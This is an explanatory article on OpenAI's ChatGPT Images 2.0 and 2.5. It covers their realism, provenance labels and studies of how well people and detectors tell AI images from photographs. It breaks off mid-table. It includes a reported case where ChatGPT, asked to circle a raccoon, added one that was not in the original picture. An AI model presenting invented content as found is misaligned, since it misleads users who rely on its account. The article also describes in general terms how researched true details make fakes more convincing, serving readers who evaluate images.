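# ChatGPT Images 2.0: photorealism, labels and telling AI images from real photographs

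## The April 2026 release and the warnings that followed

ChatGPT Images 2.0 is an image-making feature that OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, released on 21 April 2026. A user describes a picture in words, or uploads one and asks for changes, and ChatGPT returns a finished image in the conversation. The feature uses a model called GPT Image 2, an image generator, which is software that has learned from a very large number of existing pictures how to produce new ones from a written instruction (the prompt). OpenAI also sells outside developers access to the model, under the name gpt-image-2, which they can build into their own products.

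Reviewers mostly liked the results. Many of the pictures also pass easily for photographs, which revived earlier questions about how to tell whether a picture came from a camera. On the day of the release, OpenAI conceded in its safety report, the *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), "heightened realism that could, absent safeguards, allow more convincing deepfakes". A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording that falsely shows a real person, place or event.

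### Who could use it, and what came before

Images 2.0 has two modes. Instant mode turns a prompt into a picture straight away. In thinking mode, the system reasons about the request before it draws, and it can search the web, make several pictures from one prompt and check its output. Everyone got instant mode, including people on the free tier, as eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* noted.

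OpenAI limited thinking mode to paying customers but gave two slightly different accounts of which plans included it. In its launch post on X, OpenAI (2026) listed the Plus, Pro and Business plans, with Enterprise to follow "soon". The same day's entry in OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) lists "all paid ChatGPT plans", which would include the ad-supported Go plan. The discrepancy hardly matters for realism, since the free instant mode also runs on the new model.

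ChatGPT first made images by passing requests to DALL·E 3, a separate image model from 2023. OpenAI replaced it on 25 March 2025 with GPT-4o, a language model that also handles images, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT’s image generation capabilities* (2025). That version set off a craze for portraits in the style of the Japanese animation studio Ghibli. Images 1.5 followed on 16 December 2025. Axios' *ChatGPT Images swipes at Google's Nano Banana, Adobe* (2025) presented it as a response to Google's popular image generator, Nano Banana, and reported OpenAI's claims of more precise edits and up to four times the speed.

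On 8 September 2026, less than five months after releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI replaced it with Images 2.5, which was available to users on every tier. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promised more natural lighting, richer textures and a better likeness of the people in uploaded photos. The new version's safety report, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, repeated the April sentence about heightened realism almost word for word, but with Images 2.0 as the older version being surpassed.

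### First reactions

OpenAI's promotional film for the April release compared DALL·E to cave drawings and Images 2.0 to the Renaissance, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, likened the step to "going from GPT-3 to GPT-5 all at once". Gizmodo reported both comparisons in *OpenAI Unveils New Image Generator to Usher in an AI Slop ‘Renaissance’*, which used the Renaissance metaphor to criticize the tool. AI slop is a disparaging name for AI content produced in bulk with little care, and Gizmodo applied it to all of the tool's output.

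The rest of that report is mostly about business. Gizmodo described a company that wanted a viral success before an expected stock market listing. It said OpenAI had announced 900 million weekly ChatGPT users in February and would have liked to announce a billion. It guessed that photorealism, the degree to which a generated image passes for a photograph, would be the next viral style after Ghibli. The guess had some basis, because when Altman asked the OpenAI researcher Gabriel Goh on the launch livestream which style excited him most, Goh named photorealism. Gizmodo complained about slop and OpenAI's reasons for wanting more of it, but did not argue that people would be fooled.

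The warning about telling real from false reached a wide radio audience. On 27 April *Here & Now*, a programme from the Boston station WBUR, interviewed Ina Fried, the chief technology correspondent of Axios. In the introduction, in WBUR's *ChatGPT’s new image tool can 'think'* (2026), the programme, rather than Fried, warned that as "so-called 'AI slop'" becomes more realistic, "it may also get harder to tell what's real and what isn't".

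Fried's articles that week were much more cheerful. For Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine*, she spent a day with the tool. She made a memorial card for a friend's dead cat, had the tool "clean up" a photo of her cluttered bedroom, and turned snapshots of herself and her child playing sport into trading cards, with team logos the model took from the uniforms. She complained that a mock newspaper drew on old articles at the first attempt and still looked like a mock-up at the second, that a mahjong crib sheet was accurate but lacked polish, and that the added reasoning made some images slow to arrive. Axios' news item on the launch, *Images in ChatGPT are getting a major update*, doesn't warn about slop either. It quotes the OpenAI product manager Adele Li, who expected "another moment" of viral pictures.

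Axios' September test of Images 2.5, *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor*, concludes that the pictures still sometimes show hallmarks of AI "but it's definitely getting harder to tell". Li told Axios on the same occasion, "I don't want to be able to see ChatGPT in the world." She was talking about taste, and hoped that users would express their own styles instead of a single AI look. But that look also helps people recognise AI images, so an improvement in style by her standard removes a clue.

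Other reviewers in April wrote mostly about quality. HotHardware's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Delivers OpenAI's Most Realistic AI Photos Yet* reported noticeably better photorealism, with more consistent lighting and texture. On his weblog, the programmer Simon Willison thought the model had overtaken Google's Gemini, "at least for the moment". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that the model reached first place on the Image Arena leaderboard within 12 hours, by the largest margin on record. Visitors to that site compare pictures from competing models and vote for the one they prefer, so the ranking is good evidence that people liked the images. But voters already know that every picture is artificial, so their votes are weak evidence of whether the images could deceive anyone.

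Several writers found the model's text and layout more newsworthy than its photographs. Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch asked it for a Mexican restaurant's menu. Two years earlier, DALL·E 3 had produced "enchuita" and "burrto" for her; in *ChatGPT's new Images 2.0 model is surprisingly good at generating text*, she judged that a restaurant could use the new menu without customers noticing anything wrong. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils Image Model That's Better at Charts and Diagrams* (2026) described a product aimed at professionals. Caswell, in *ChatGPT just launched Images 2.0, and it finally fixes warped text*, similarly found it more about getting work done than going viral.

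Reactions in the press differed on whether the release would reduce AI slop. In *OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 Wants to End AI Slop*, Nash saw the cleaner layouts and legible text as a move away from joke pictures and towards brochures and guides. The top-rated reader comment under MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026) was "Just what we need: more ai slop", though it had a score of only eight votes. The word also appeared in coverage of the next version, in Android Authority's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 can generate and edit your AI slop poster* (2026).

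### Three different worries

The radio programme's sentence links slop with the difficulty of telling what is real. It combines at least three problems that call for different evidence, though much of the discussion since has treated them as one.

Slop is a problem of quantity. It fills search results and social feeds with pictures made with little effort, even when every viewer knows that a machine made them. Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text* reports that the model can return up to eight pictures from one request. Willison paid about 40 cents, at developers' prices, for one very large and detailed picture. By September OpenAI counted more than 3 billion images a week across ChatGPT and its developer service. That total includes birthday cards and business graphics as well as junk, so it indicates scale but not how much is slop. Greater realism has no obvious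 bearing on this problem, because unwanted pictures are a nuisance even when they are flawless.

A single convincing fake can also do harm if the right person believes it for long enough to pay a claim or share a rumour. OpenAI's April warning covered deepfakes of this kind, including political and sexual imagery of real people and false pictures of places and events. Soon after the GPT-4o generator came out, TechRadar's *ChatGPT images are so good it’s almost impossible to tell* pointed out that people could already use it to fake receipts. A receipt is a text-rich image, one whose message lies mainly in its text and layout, and it can deceive without showing a face or a landscape. Forging one takes the same skill that produced Silberling's harmless menu. The risk depends less on the average quality of AI images than on what a determined person can get out of the tool and whether the recipient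 has any reason to check.

The last worry is that people may stop believing real photographs once they know that a machine could have made any picture, and that anyone embarrassed by a real photograph can dismiss it as AI. This can happen even if nobody has made a fake. The TechRadar article also touched on this worry, predicting that everyone would have to become less trusting of images online. Some distrust is sensible, but if people distrust every image, they can no longer use photographs as evidence.

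Measures against one of these problems can be useless against another, or even make it worse. A label that ordinary users leave in place would help a social network identify slop, but a forger has good reason to remove it. Software that flags pictures too readily might catch more forgeries but also mark real photographs as fake.

### Judging the picture and reading the label

One of the two broad ways to find out whether an image came from a generator is to examine the picture. People do this by eye or with a detector, which is software that estimates whether AI made the image. The detector looks only at the image and relies on patterns it has learned from real and generated examples.

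A detector's recall is the share of fakes it catches, and its false positive rate is the share of real photographs it wrongly flags. Either figure alone can mislead about how well the detector works. For example, a program that called every picture a fake would have perfect recall.

Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are AI-made, with a detector that has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It catches 90 of the fakes but also flags 45 of the 900 real photographs, so a third of the pictures it flags are real. If only 10 of the 1,000 pictures are fakes, the same detector catches 9 of them and flags about 50 real photographs, so more than four in five of the pictures it flags are real. A detector that does well on a test set with equal numbers of real and fake pictures can therefore flag mostly real photographs where fakes are rare.

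Both terms also apply to filters that look for forbidden content. A recall figure in OpenAI's safety report is the share of rule-breaking images that OpenAI's checks caught. It does not measure whether a viewer could recognise those images as artificial.

Detection is also difficult because generators keep changing. In an older Scientific American article, the computer scientist Wael AbdAlmageed called the contest "an arms race" and did not expect either side to win soon. The article explained that some generators contain their own detection program and use its results in training to make their output harder to detect.

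The other way to identify an AI image is for its maker to mark it, using metadata or a watermark. Metadata is information stored in the image file but not in the picture itself, such as the date and place a phone records with a photo. OpenAI adds a signed record of the image's origin to the metadata, using an open industry standard called C2PA. A watermark is part of the picture. It can be visible, like a logo in the corner, or a pattern in the pixels that is too faint to see and that only matching software can find.

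OpenAI has moved away from visible labels. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT's New AI Image Generator Looks Scarily Good* (2025) noted that the GPT-4o generator dropped DALL·E's visible mark and kept the C2PA record. With Images 2.0, OpenAI added an invisible watermark. Viewers therefore see no label on these images, and have to know that there is something to check and where to check it. Finding either mark is good evidence that a picture came from OpenAI's tools, but a picture with neither may be a photograph, the work of another company's generator, or an OpenAI image that has lost its labels.

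## What makes the images more convincing

If a picture has no label, viewers have to judge it by its content. That used to work fairly often, because image generators made mistakes anyone could spot, such as DALL·E 3 writing "burrto" for "burrito" on a menu. ChatGPT Images 2.0 makes fewer of these mistakes, partly because its picture quality is better, but also because it can spell, look things up and keep a person looking the same from one image to the next.

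OpenAI promoted most of these abilities as help with ordinary work. In Thurrott's *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT Images 2.0*, a company representative said the main improvements were in following detailed instructions, rendering dense text, placing objects, and handling different aspect ratios and languages. The representative didn't list photorealism, but several of these improvements also make a fake more believable.

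### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has published very little about how the system works, though it has written a good deal about what it can do. In its April safety report, OpenAI said the model has more knowledge of the world, follows instructions more closely and produces finer detail. Neither that report nor the September announcement of Images 2.5 describes the model's architecture, size or training images.

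*Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews current image generators and how people come to treat their output as evidence. Most of these generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left, but the details differ between products. OpenAI does not say in either document whether GPT Image 2 works this way, so any explanation of its realism based on its internal design is a guess.

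rgb.ir's *GPT Image 2*, a reference page for users in Iran, lists figures for developers from OpenAI's documentation. The longer side of an image can be up to 3,840 pixels. A 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image costs $0.006, $0.053 or $0.211, depending on the quality setting.

### Light, skin and texture

Every photograph carries traces of the camera. Things too near or too far away to be in focus blur, moving things smear, and in poor light the sensor adds grain, which varies with the brightness of each spot. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *TRIG*, argue that realistic texture is therefore different from sharpness. A generator can draw a crisp face and still get the skin wrong, for example by smoothing one patch for no optical reason or by adding the same grain to light and dark areas. Viewers may then feel that something is off without being able to point to it.

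Reviewers had the impression in April that light and texture had improved, and OpenAI promised more of both in September. TRIG tries to measure how realistic the texture is. Xu and colleagues began with a network that had learned to tell real textures, such as brick, grass and wood, from artificial ones. They then took ordinary photographs, damaged some regions with blur, noise or the loss of fine detail, and trained an added part of the network to mark the damage. The finished tool calculates how far the texture of a large set of generated pictures is from that of a large set of photographs.

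Two separate sets of real photographs were 0.105 apart. The closest of the twelve generators was 0.438 from the photographs, and the furthest was 1.329. The generated pictures tended to score worse on the main subject than on the background, while photographs scored slightly better on the main subject.

The study did not test GPT Image 2. Its twelve generators were all research models that made images only 256 pixels square, so it shows what a generator can still get wrong even when it composes a picture well, but not how much of the gap OpenAI has closed.

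*The Search for Statistical Indistinguishability Between Real and Fake Images* (2026) sets a stricter standard, counting generated pictures as perfect only if neither people nor a trained program can do better than guessing at telling them from real ones. In one of its tests, a program distinguished real faces from those made by StyleGAN, a generator from 2019, with close to 100% accuracy. A picture can therefore look real to people and still differ statistically from a photograph in ways that software can detect. This test doesn't show whether detectors can do the same with GPT Image 2.

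### Text, recurring people and repeated edits

Garbled lettering was a useful clue because viewers could spot it without knowing anything about optics. It also appeared in pictures that weren't about text, on shop fronts, name badges and number plates. OpenAI worked on rendering text in many scripts. Particle.news' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Reasoning, 2K Output and Multilingual Text* lists Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Hindi and Bengali, and Trilogy AI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Explained* describes launch examples that included Japanese posters, a Hindi recipe and layouts that mixed several writing systems.

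The change matters even more for text-rich images. Wu and colleagues suggest asking whether the text is legible and consistent enough to get past the first person who handles the image. An accounts clerk who sees a supplier's invoices every week will notice more than someone who has never seen one.

Keeping a person or object the same across several pictures removes another check. Someone who doubts a photograph can ask for one taken from a different angle, which a forger could not convincingly supply when the generator drew a new face each time. Thinking mode can produce what eWeek called consistent sets of images from one request, and a user can supply reference pictures to put the same real person into a series of invented scenes. Wu and colleagues conclude that agreement between such pictures is weak corroboration, since they all derive from the same references. Google says its Nano Banana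 Pro can handle up to fourteen reference pictures and five recurring characters. OpenAI has published no such limit, according to rgb.ir, though its documentation has an example with four input images.

Editing is perhaps the hardest of these abilities for a viewer to counter, because the user can start with a real photograph. If a user adds a dent to a picture of a car, the street, the light and the number plate all come from the original photograph, so checking them won't reveal the edit. The user can then request further edits to fix any errors the last one introduced. OpenAI said in September that Images 2.5 is better at changing only what the user asked for, and that long series of edits no longer degrade the picture. Users can also place a comment directly on the part they want changed, such as a badly drawn hand.

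Low cost also makes the images that viewers see more convincing. A hundred attempts cost $5.30 at the medium price, and a user can discard all but the best one. Because users can also repair flaws step by step, Wu and colleagues recommend that safety tests follow whole sequences of edits instead of single prompts.

### From one line to a researched picture

Thinking mode combines several of these abilities. Suppose a user types one line asking for a photograph of a water main that burst this morning outside their town's railway station, although no main actually burst. In instant mode, the model has to rely on what it learned in training, so it may show a generic station, or the right one as it looked before its last renovation.

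In thinking mode, the system first works out what such a picture needs, perhaps the station's front, the railway company's logo and that day's weather, and searches the web for them. It then plans where the water, the sign and the crowd should go, draws the picture and checks the result. If the station's name is misspelled, it can try again. The user gets a finished scene, or up to eight views of it.

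The station is made up, but Particle.news and eWeek report that the system does search, plan a layout, verify the result and make a coherent set of images. OpenAI has not published how the system moves between these steps or how many attempts it makes. OpenAI's filters also check the request and the finished picture, and could block this one. If they don't, the picture will combine the user's one false sentence with true details added by the system.

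### Why correct details help a false story

A careful viewer would look up those true details. Wu and colleagues warn that accurate context can make a false claim harder to spot, and give the example of a real street sign or company logo in a picture of an incident that never happened.

A correct detail is stronger evidence that a picture is real when fakes often get that detail wrong. Its strength is the share of real photographs in which the detail is right divided by the share of fakes in which it is right. If a station sign is correct in practically every real photograph but in only one fake out of five, a correct sign multiplies the odds that the picture is real by five. Three such details multiply the odds by 125 if fakes get them right or wrong independently.

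Now say that generators with web search get each detail right nine times out of ten. One correct detail multiplies the odds by only about 1.1, and three of them by about 1.4. The numbers are invented, but the direction isn't in doubt. A viewer who goes on treating a correct sign as strong evidence will put far too much trust in the picture, and the more details they check, the more confident they become. (In practice the details aren't independent either. A system that has looked up the station will tend to get all of them right together, so the third adds even less than the arithmetic suggests.)

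A wrong detail is still strong evidence that a picture is fake, but in this example only one fake in ten has one, down from four in five. The details also don't help the viewer determine whether a pipe burst. The viewer needs a source outside the picture for that, such as the water company or someone who was at the station.

### What the leaderboards measured

The best-known numbers for GPT Image 2 come from blind votes, in which people don't know which model made which picture. On launch day, Arena (2026), which runs the Image Arena leaderboard, confirmed the widely reported 242-point lead over Google's Nano Banana 2 for pictures made from text, with GPT Image 2 rated 1512. Its leads were smaller in editing, at 125 points for edits to a single image and 90 for edits that combine several.

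Such ratings use the Elo scale from chess. A lead of *d* points means the higher-rated model should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes between the two. A lead of 242 points corresponds to about 80%, 125 points to 67% and 90 points to 63%. BestHub's *GPT-Image-2 Dominates Image Generation* breaks the launch lead down by category, with 316 points for text, 296 for portraits and 247 for photorealistic and film-like pictures. If those figures are right, the model's lead was wider for lettering than for photorealism.

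The lead later shrank. On 5 May, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site updated the score to reflect votes from its "full user base". By 12 August, rgb.ir recorded 1381 points for the model and 1336 for the runner-up, a 45-point gap that implies the model would win about 56% of votes between the two. It isn't clear how much of the decline came from the update and how much from newer rivals. The drop in the rating means little on its own, because these scales shift over time. On Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, a second site with blind votes, GPT Image 2 earlier had 1339 points and led its predecessor by 74. After the September release, it had 1171 points but still led by 66.

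That second site is useful for comparing OpenAI's models because it rates them all on one scale. The last column applies the formula above to the ratings Artificial Analysis gave after Images 2.5 was released.

| Model | Released | Rating | Expected share of votes for GPT Image 2 against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | September 2023 | 776 | 91% |
| GPT Image 1 | April 2025 | 1010 | 72% |
| GPT Image 1.5 | December 2025 | 1105 | 59% |
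| GPT Image 2 | April 2026 | 1171 | – |
| GPT Image 2.5 Flare | September 2026 | 1189 | 47% |
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst | September 2026 | 1195 | 47% |

Progress since 2023 is clear, but the latest gains are modest. Voters would still choose GPT Image 2 over its successors nearly half the time. Arena tests GPT Image 2 at medium quality and Artificial Analysis tests it at high quality, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

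All these votes measure which picture people prefer, not whether it could pass for a photograph. Voters may be choosing a picture for its clever composition, correct spelling or a pretty face.

Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) tested the last possibility in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*. They asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had made every face, although half were real photographs. Participants tended to rank faces higher when they found them more attractive, even when comparing two real photographs. Telling participants to judge only the fidelity or quality of the image weakened the bias but did not remove it.

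The researchers then used these rankings to simulate a leaderboard contest between the less attractive real faces and the more attractive artificial ones. Over 10,000 runs, the artificial faces finished about 124 points ahead. When the researchers reversed the selection, the real faces won only narrowly. The artificial faces came from an older research model, so the result is not evidence about GPT Image 2 in particular. But it shows that genuine photographs can lose a preference vote by a wide margin, so winning such a vote does not prove that an image looks more like a photograph.

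People answer differently when the question is about realism. Xu and colleagues had 24 participants make 4,800 comparisons, asking which picture had the more realistic surface texture. Real photographs scored well above all eight generators tested. The two studies used different pictures, so the wording of the question may not fully explain the difference, but a leaderboard that asked about realism might well rank the generators differently.

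The images people prefer are sometimes also the ones they find realistic. Mannering and colleagues cite an experiment by Makowski and colleagues in which people briefly saw faces, all of them real, and were more inclined to call the attractive ones real. So an attractive face may both win votes and avoid suspicion. But a dull, badly framed snapshot of a damaged parcel would do poorly on a leaderboard, even though it is exactly what a shop expects to receive with a complaint.

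### The flaws that remained

Willison (2026), in *Where's the raccoon with the ham radio?*, asked GPT Image 2 to draw a crowded scene in the style of the *Where's Wally?* books, with a raccoon hidden in it. At the default settings, the model drew a lake, a large crowd and an amateur radio booth, but neither Willison nor Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, could find a raccoon. At high quality and the largest size, the model drew the raccoon at the bottom left. A user of the forum Hacker News then gave ChatGPT one of the pictures in which Willison had found no raccoon and asked it to circle the animal. ChatGPT added a raccoon that was not in the original and circled it in red.

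The system left out a raccoon that the user had asked for and then, in another person's test, made one up. These defects matter to anyone who relies on the output, but they do little to help a stranger tell whether a picture is artificial, because only the person who wrote the prompt knows that it should include a raccoon.

Factual mistakes are similarly limited as evidence that AI made a graphic. The first version of Fried's mock newspaper drew on old articles, and in September OpenAI promised "more accurate content" in pictures with real-world information, which implies that the April model still got some facts wrong. A reader can catch a false figure in a chart by looking it up. The error discredits the chart but doesn't show whether a person or AI made it, since human designers publish wrong figures too.

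Layout is a better clue. According to OpenAI's developer guide, as quoted by rgb.ir, the model "can still struggle with precise text placement and clarity". A line of text that sits slightly too low could reveal that a bank's standard letter is forged if the recipient has a genuine one to compare it with, though nobody would notice it on an invented poster.

Users have also complained of noise patterns in pictures from Images 2.5. These complaints don't establish how common the problem is, and grain alone doesn't prove that an image is generated, because photographs have it too. By Xu and colleagues' reasoning, grain that stays the same in bright and dark areas is more suspicious than grain that gathers in the shadows. This difference may be lost in a small or blurry copy, because when the researchers blurred their test pictures, the texture scores of the photographs and the generated images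 moved closer together.

These flaws are most useful for spotting AI images from people who aren't trying to deceive anyone or who don't look closely at what they post. A determined forger can look for the same flaws before posting, and edit them out or generate another picture.

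## How well people tell the images from photographs

People's average accuracy at telling AI images from photographs ranges from about 54%, little better than guessing, to about 85%, depending on the experiment. No controlled study seems to have measured this for GPT Image 2, so the evidence comes from other generators, including OpenAI's earlier ones.

### Scores from 54% to 85%

Microsoft's online quiz Real or Not showed each visitor 15 random pictures from stock photo libraries and various AI models, according to TechSpot. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 people and found that 62% were correct. Windows Central's *Only slightly better than a coin flip* reported a rate of 63% for the AI images alone. Visitors did somewhat better with pictures of people (65%) than with landscapes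 (59%). PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) quoted the researchers' view that these results probably overestimate what people can do now, because generators keep improving.

Some of the most convincing fakes in the quiz came from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier type of image generator. GAN-made faces fooled about 55% of viewers, which TechSpot attributed partly to their resemblance to low-quality photographs. Real photographs with an AI-made element inserted, like those ChatGPT's editing can produce, were also convincing.

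In a smaller web experiment from December 2025, people scored lower on harder pictures. The experiment used 120 deliberately difficult ones, some real and the others carefully chosen from the output of the generator Midjourney. The 165 users saw 20 at a time and got 54% right, and they hardly improved when they tried again.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, found that people did far better. Between August 2025 and January 2026, 1,664 adults each judged 20 portraits, one at a time. Half of the portraits were real photographs. The researchers made the rest by generating new versions of such photographs with ChatGPT's GPT-4o generator and Google's Imagen 3. The average score was 85.2% and the median 90%.

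Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the data, with three more participants, in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*. Participants had recognised about 80% of the portraits from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2025 generator, which implies about 89% for those from Imagen 3. The GPT-4o portraits were therefore harder to detect.

### Why the scores differ

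Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of pictures. The Midjourney set contained only difficult cases. Kim and colleagues describe their task as narrow and clean, since every picture was a single portrait and half of them were fake. Participants also saw four practice portraits, with answers, before they started. The higher score is closer to how often people recognise a typical ChatGPT portrait from 2025, while the lower one is more relevant to fraud, because forgers also pick their best attempts.

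Subject matter makes a difference too. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested the kind of picture people send to a shop, an insurer or a small claims court. They collected 200 real photographs of things like dented cars, spoiled food, receipts and parcels on doorsteps, leaving out any that looked professionally staged. GPT-4o described each photograph, including any bad light or clumsy framing, and six generators each made a picture from the description.

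The 136 non-specialist participants got 64.8% right overall. They got 48.5% right on pictures from Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% on those from Flux-2-Max, the two strongest generators. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 was one of the other four. The pictures had no faces to examine, and the generators were told to include blur and bad framing, without which a polished picture might look suspicious.

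Age had a large effect in the portrait study. Participants in their twenties scored 88.5% and those in their thirties 87.7%, but the average fell to 80.5% for people in their forties, 71.8% in their fifties and 65.9% in their sixties. The overall average was 85% because the volunteers were fairly young, and it would have been about 79% with equal numbers from each decade.

People using a computer scored 3.65 points higher than people using a phone, and scores fell with age more than twice as steeply on phones. This comparison is only suggestive, because participants chose their own device, and few older ones chose a computer. But a small screen does hide fine texture, and participants on phones who said they had looked at texture scored about four points higher than similar participants who hadn't.

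Viewing time is another difference. Users in the Midjourney experiment took 7.3 seconds on average to answer, while someone scrolling through a social feed spends less than seven seconds on most pictures and isn't looking for fakes. In an earlier experiment with more than 50,000 participants, accuracy depended on how long each picture stayed on the screen and how complicated the scene was.

### Newer generators are not always harder to spot

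People appear to be worse at identifying AI images from newer generators, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that US adults identified about 71% of images from early Midjourney models but only 54% of those from models released since 2025.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) found a less orderly pattern with faces in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*. They assigned each of 524 participants to one of five generators and tested them before and after a short lesson, which covered either AI faces in general or that particular generator. The most recent pictures came from ChatGPT when GPT-5 was its language model. The table gives the scores for judging one face at a time, and its pre-lesson column combines the two lesson groups.

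| Generator | Year | Correct before the lesson | Change after a general lesson | Change after a lesson on that generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57% | +11.1 points | +10.4 points |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65% | +6.7 | +14.1 |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 72% | +4.5 | +13.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 89% | −6.8 | +8.0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | 2025 | 78% | +0.6 | +11.9 |

The faces hardest to tell from photographs came from StyleGAN2, the oldest generator. It can make little besides faces, but it makes them well, and its mistakes are small and local. Stable Diffusion and ChatGPT can draw almost anything, but their faces often had a polished, idealised look that people noticed without training. This difference between generators also explains why Guo and colleagues disagree with much of the earlier literature. They found nine previous studies reporting accuracy for realistic AI faces,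 and in many of them untrained people performed close to chance. Most of that work used GAN faces, especially from StyleGAN2.

Das's figures are compatible with those of Guo and colleagues. A generator's release date is a poor guide to how its faces compare with those from a completely different kind of system, but images from successive general-purpose models may still be getting harder to recognise. The comparison between general-purpose models is the relevant one for ChatGPT.

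### Why fakes and photographs need separate scores

An overall score doesn't show how often a viewer mistakes photographs for fakes or fakes for photographs. A viewer who calls every image fake without looking will catch every fake and wrongly reject every photograph. That viewer would score 50% on a test with 10 fakes and 10 photographs, and 90% on a test with 18 fakes and 2 photographs.

A score on fakes alone can also understate how well people tell fakes from photographs. Suppose a cautious viewer catches only 5 of 10 fakes but accepts 9 of 10 photographs as real. Tossing a coin would also catch about half of the fakes, but it would reject about half of the photographs too, and this viewer rejects only one in ten. So the 54% in Das's title, or the 48.5% on Gemini's pictures, amounts to guessing only if the same people call about half of all real photographs fake. If they rejected fewer,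 they could tell the difference to some extent and were calling pictures real when unsure.

Psychologists separate the two things with signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written *d*′, measures how well a viewer tells fakes from photographs:

*d*′ = Z(share of fakes called fake) − Z(share of photographs called fake)

Z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The coin-tosser has a *d*′ of 0, and the cautious viewer has 0 − (−1.28), or 1.28. A second number, the criterion, shows which answer the viewer favours, and is zero for someone who makes both kinds of mistake equally often.

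The participants in the portrait study were remarkably even-handed by this measure. They were right about 85.7% of the photographs and 84.7% of the AI portraits, which works out at a *d*′ of about 2.1. Their criterion stayed near zero at every age. Older participants were therefore no more gullible or suspicious than younger ones, only less able to see the difference. (The strongest AI models of July 2026 beat even the people in their twenties, though they leaned further towards one answer or the other.)

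Other groups are less balanced. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) tested 32 US government intelligence analysts. Those who rarely used generative AI called about 40% of real photographs fake, compared with 18.5% for those who used it daily. The groups were too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but the difference fits the worry that people will stop believing real photographs.

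Which mistake is worse depends on the situation. Kamali and colleagues recount that after a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, somebody posted an AI image of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, and 32 services ran late. The delays were a nuisance, but the result could have been much worse if staff had dismissed a real picture of the damage as AI.

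### Confidence

In a Verasight survey of 1,509 US adults in the summer of 2025, 57% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether AI had made a text, image or video (*Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*).

Researchers at UNSW Sydney and the Australian National University (ANU) tested whether such confidence is justified for faces. They recruited 125 people, including 36 "super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at recognising real faces, and removed AI faces with obvious flaws beforehand. ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) reports that both groups were confident, although ordinary participants did only slightly better than chance and the super-recognisers did only slightly better than them.

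The psychologist Amy Dawel, one of the researchers, thinks familiarity is partly to blame. People have played with ChatGPT or DALL·E and assume that all AI faces look like that, while the most advanced face generators are more realistic. Her explanation fits the results of Guo and colleagues, whose participants found ChatGPT's faces much easier to identify than StyleGAN2's. Under her explanation, the ANU result is weaker evidence about ChatGPT than its headline suggests. There is also some reason to worry about each new version, because people who learned what ChatGPT's pictures looked like in 2025 may keep looking for the same signs.

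In the portrait study, people who rated themselves as good at the task tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.38. This is compatible with the Australian finding, because a group can be overconfident on average while its more confident members still do better than the others. The correlation is too weak to rely on in an individual case, such as when an editor must decide whether to trust a colleague who says a picture is obviously real.

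### Whether training helps

Kamali and colleagues tested their analysts before and after a 30-minute lesson. Each analyst first judged 40 pictures, with no time limit. An expert then showed them 50 AI images and 7 photographs and explained what to look for, such as impossible anatomy, plastic-looking skin, objects that couldn't work and shadows in the wrong place. After the lesson, each analyst judged 40 different pictures. The researchers collected 2,544 answers over the two rounds.

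They report that the lesson raised overall accuracy by 9 percentage points, from 72%. They say most of the improvement came from real photographs, on which accuracy rose by 14.2 points, though the margin of error runs from less than 1 point to nearly 28. That would be important, because earlier lessons tended to make people suspicious of all images. In one earlier study they cite, training improved accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but reduced it on real ones by 5.

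Half of the analysts saw picture set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other half saw them in the opposite order. One group improved by about 10 points and the other by about 1, so the 9 points are the difference between their improvements. Both groups took the lesson, so this difference can't isolate its effect.

Let *a* and *b* be untrained analysts' accuracy on sets A and B, and *t* the benefit of the lesson. The group that started with set A improves by *b* + *t* − *a*, and the other group by *a* + *t* − *b*. The second improvement minus the first is 2(*a* − *b*), which depends only on how much easier one set was than the other. The average of the two improvements is *t*, the benefit of the lesson.

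The paper's regression table allows that comparison. The figures below come from its rounded values, so they could be off by a point or so.

| | Set A, before the lesson | Set A, after | Set B, before the lesson | Set B, after | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
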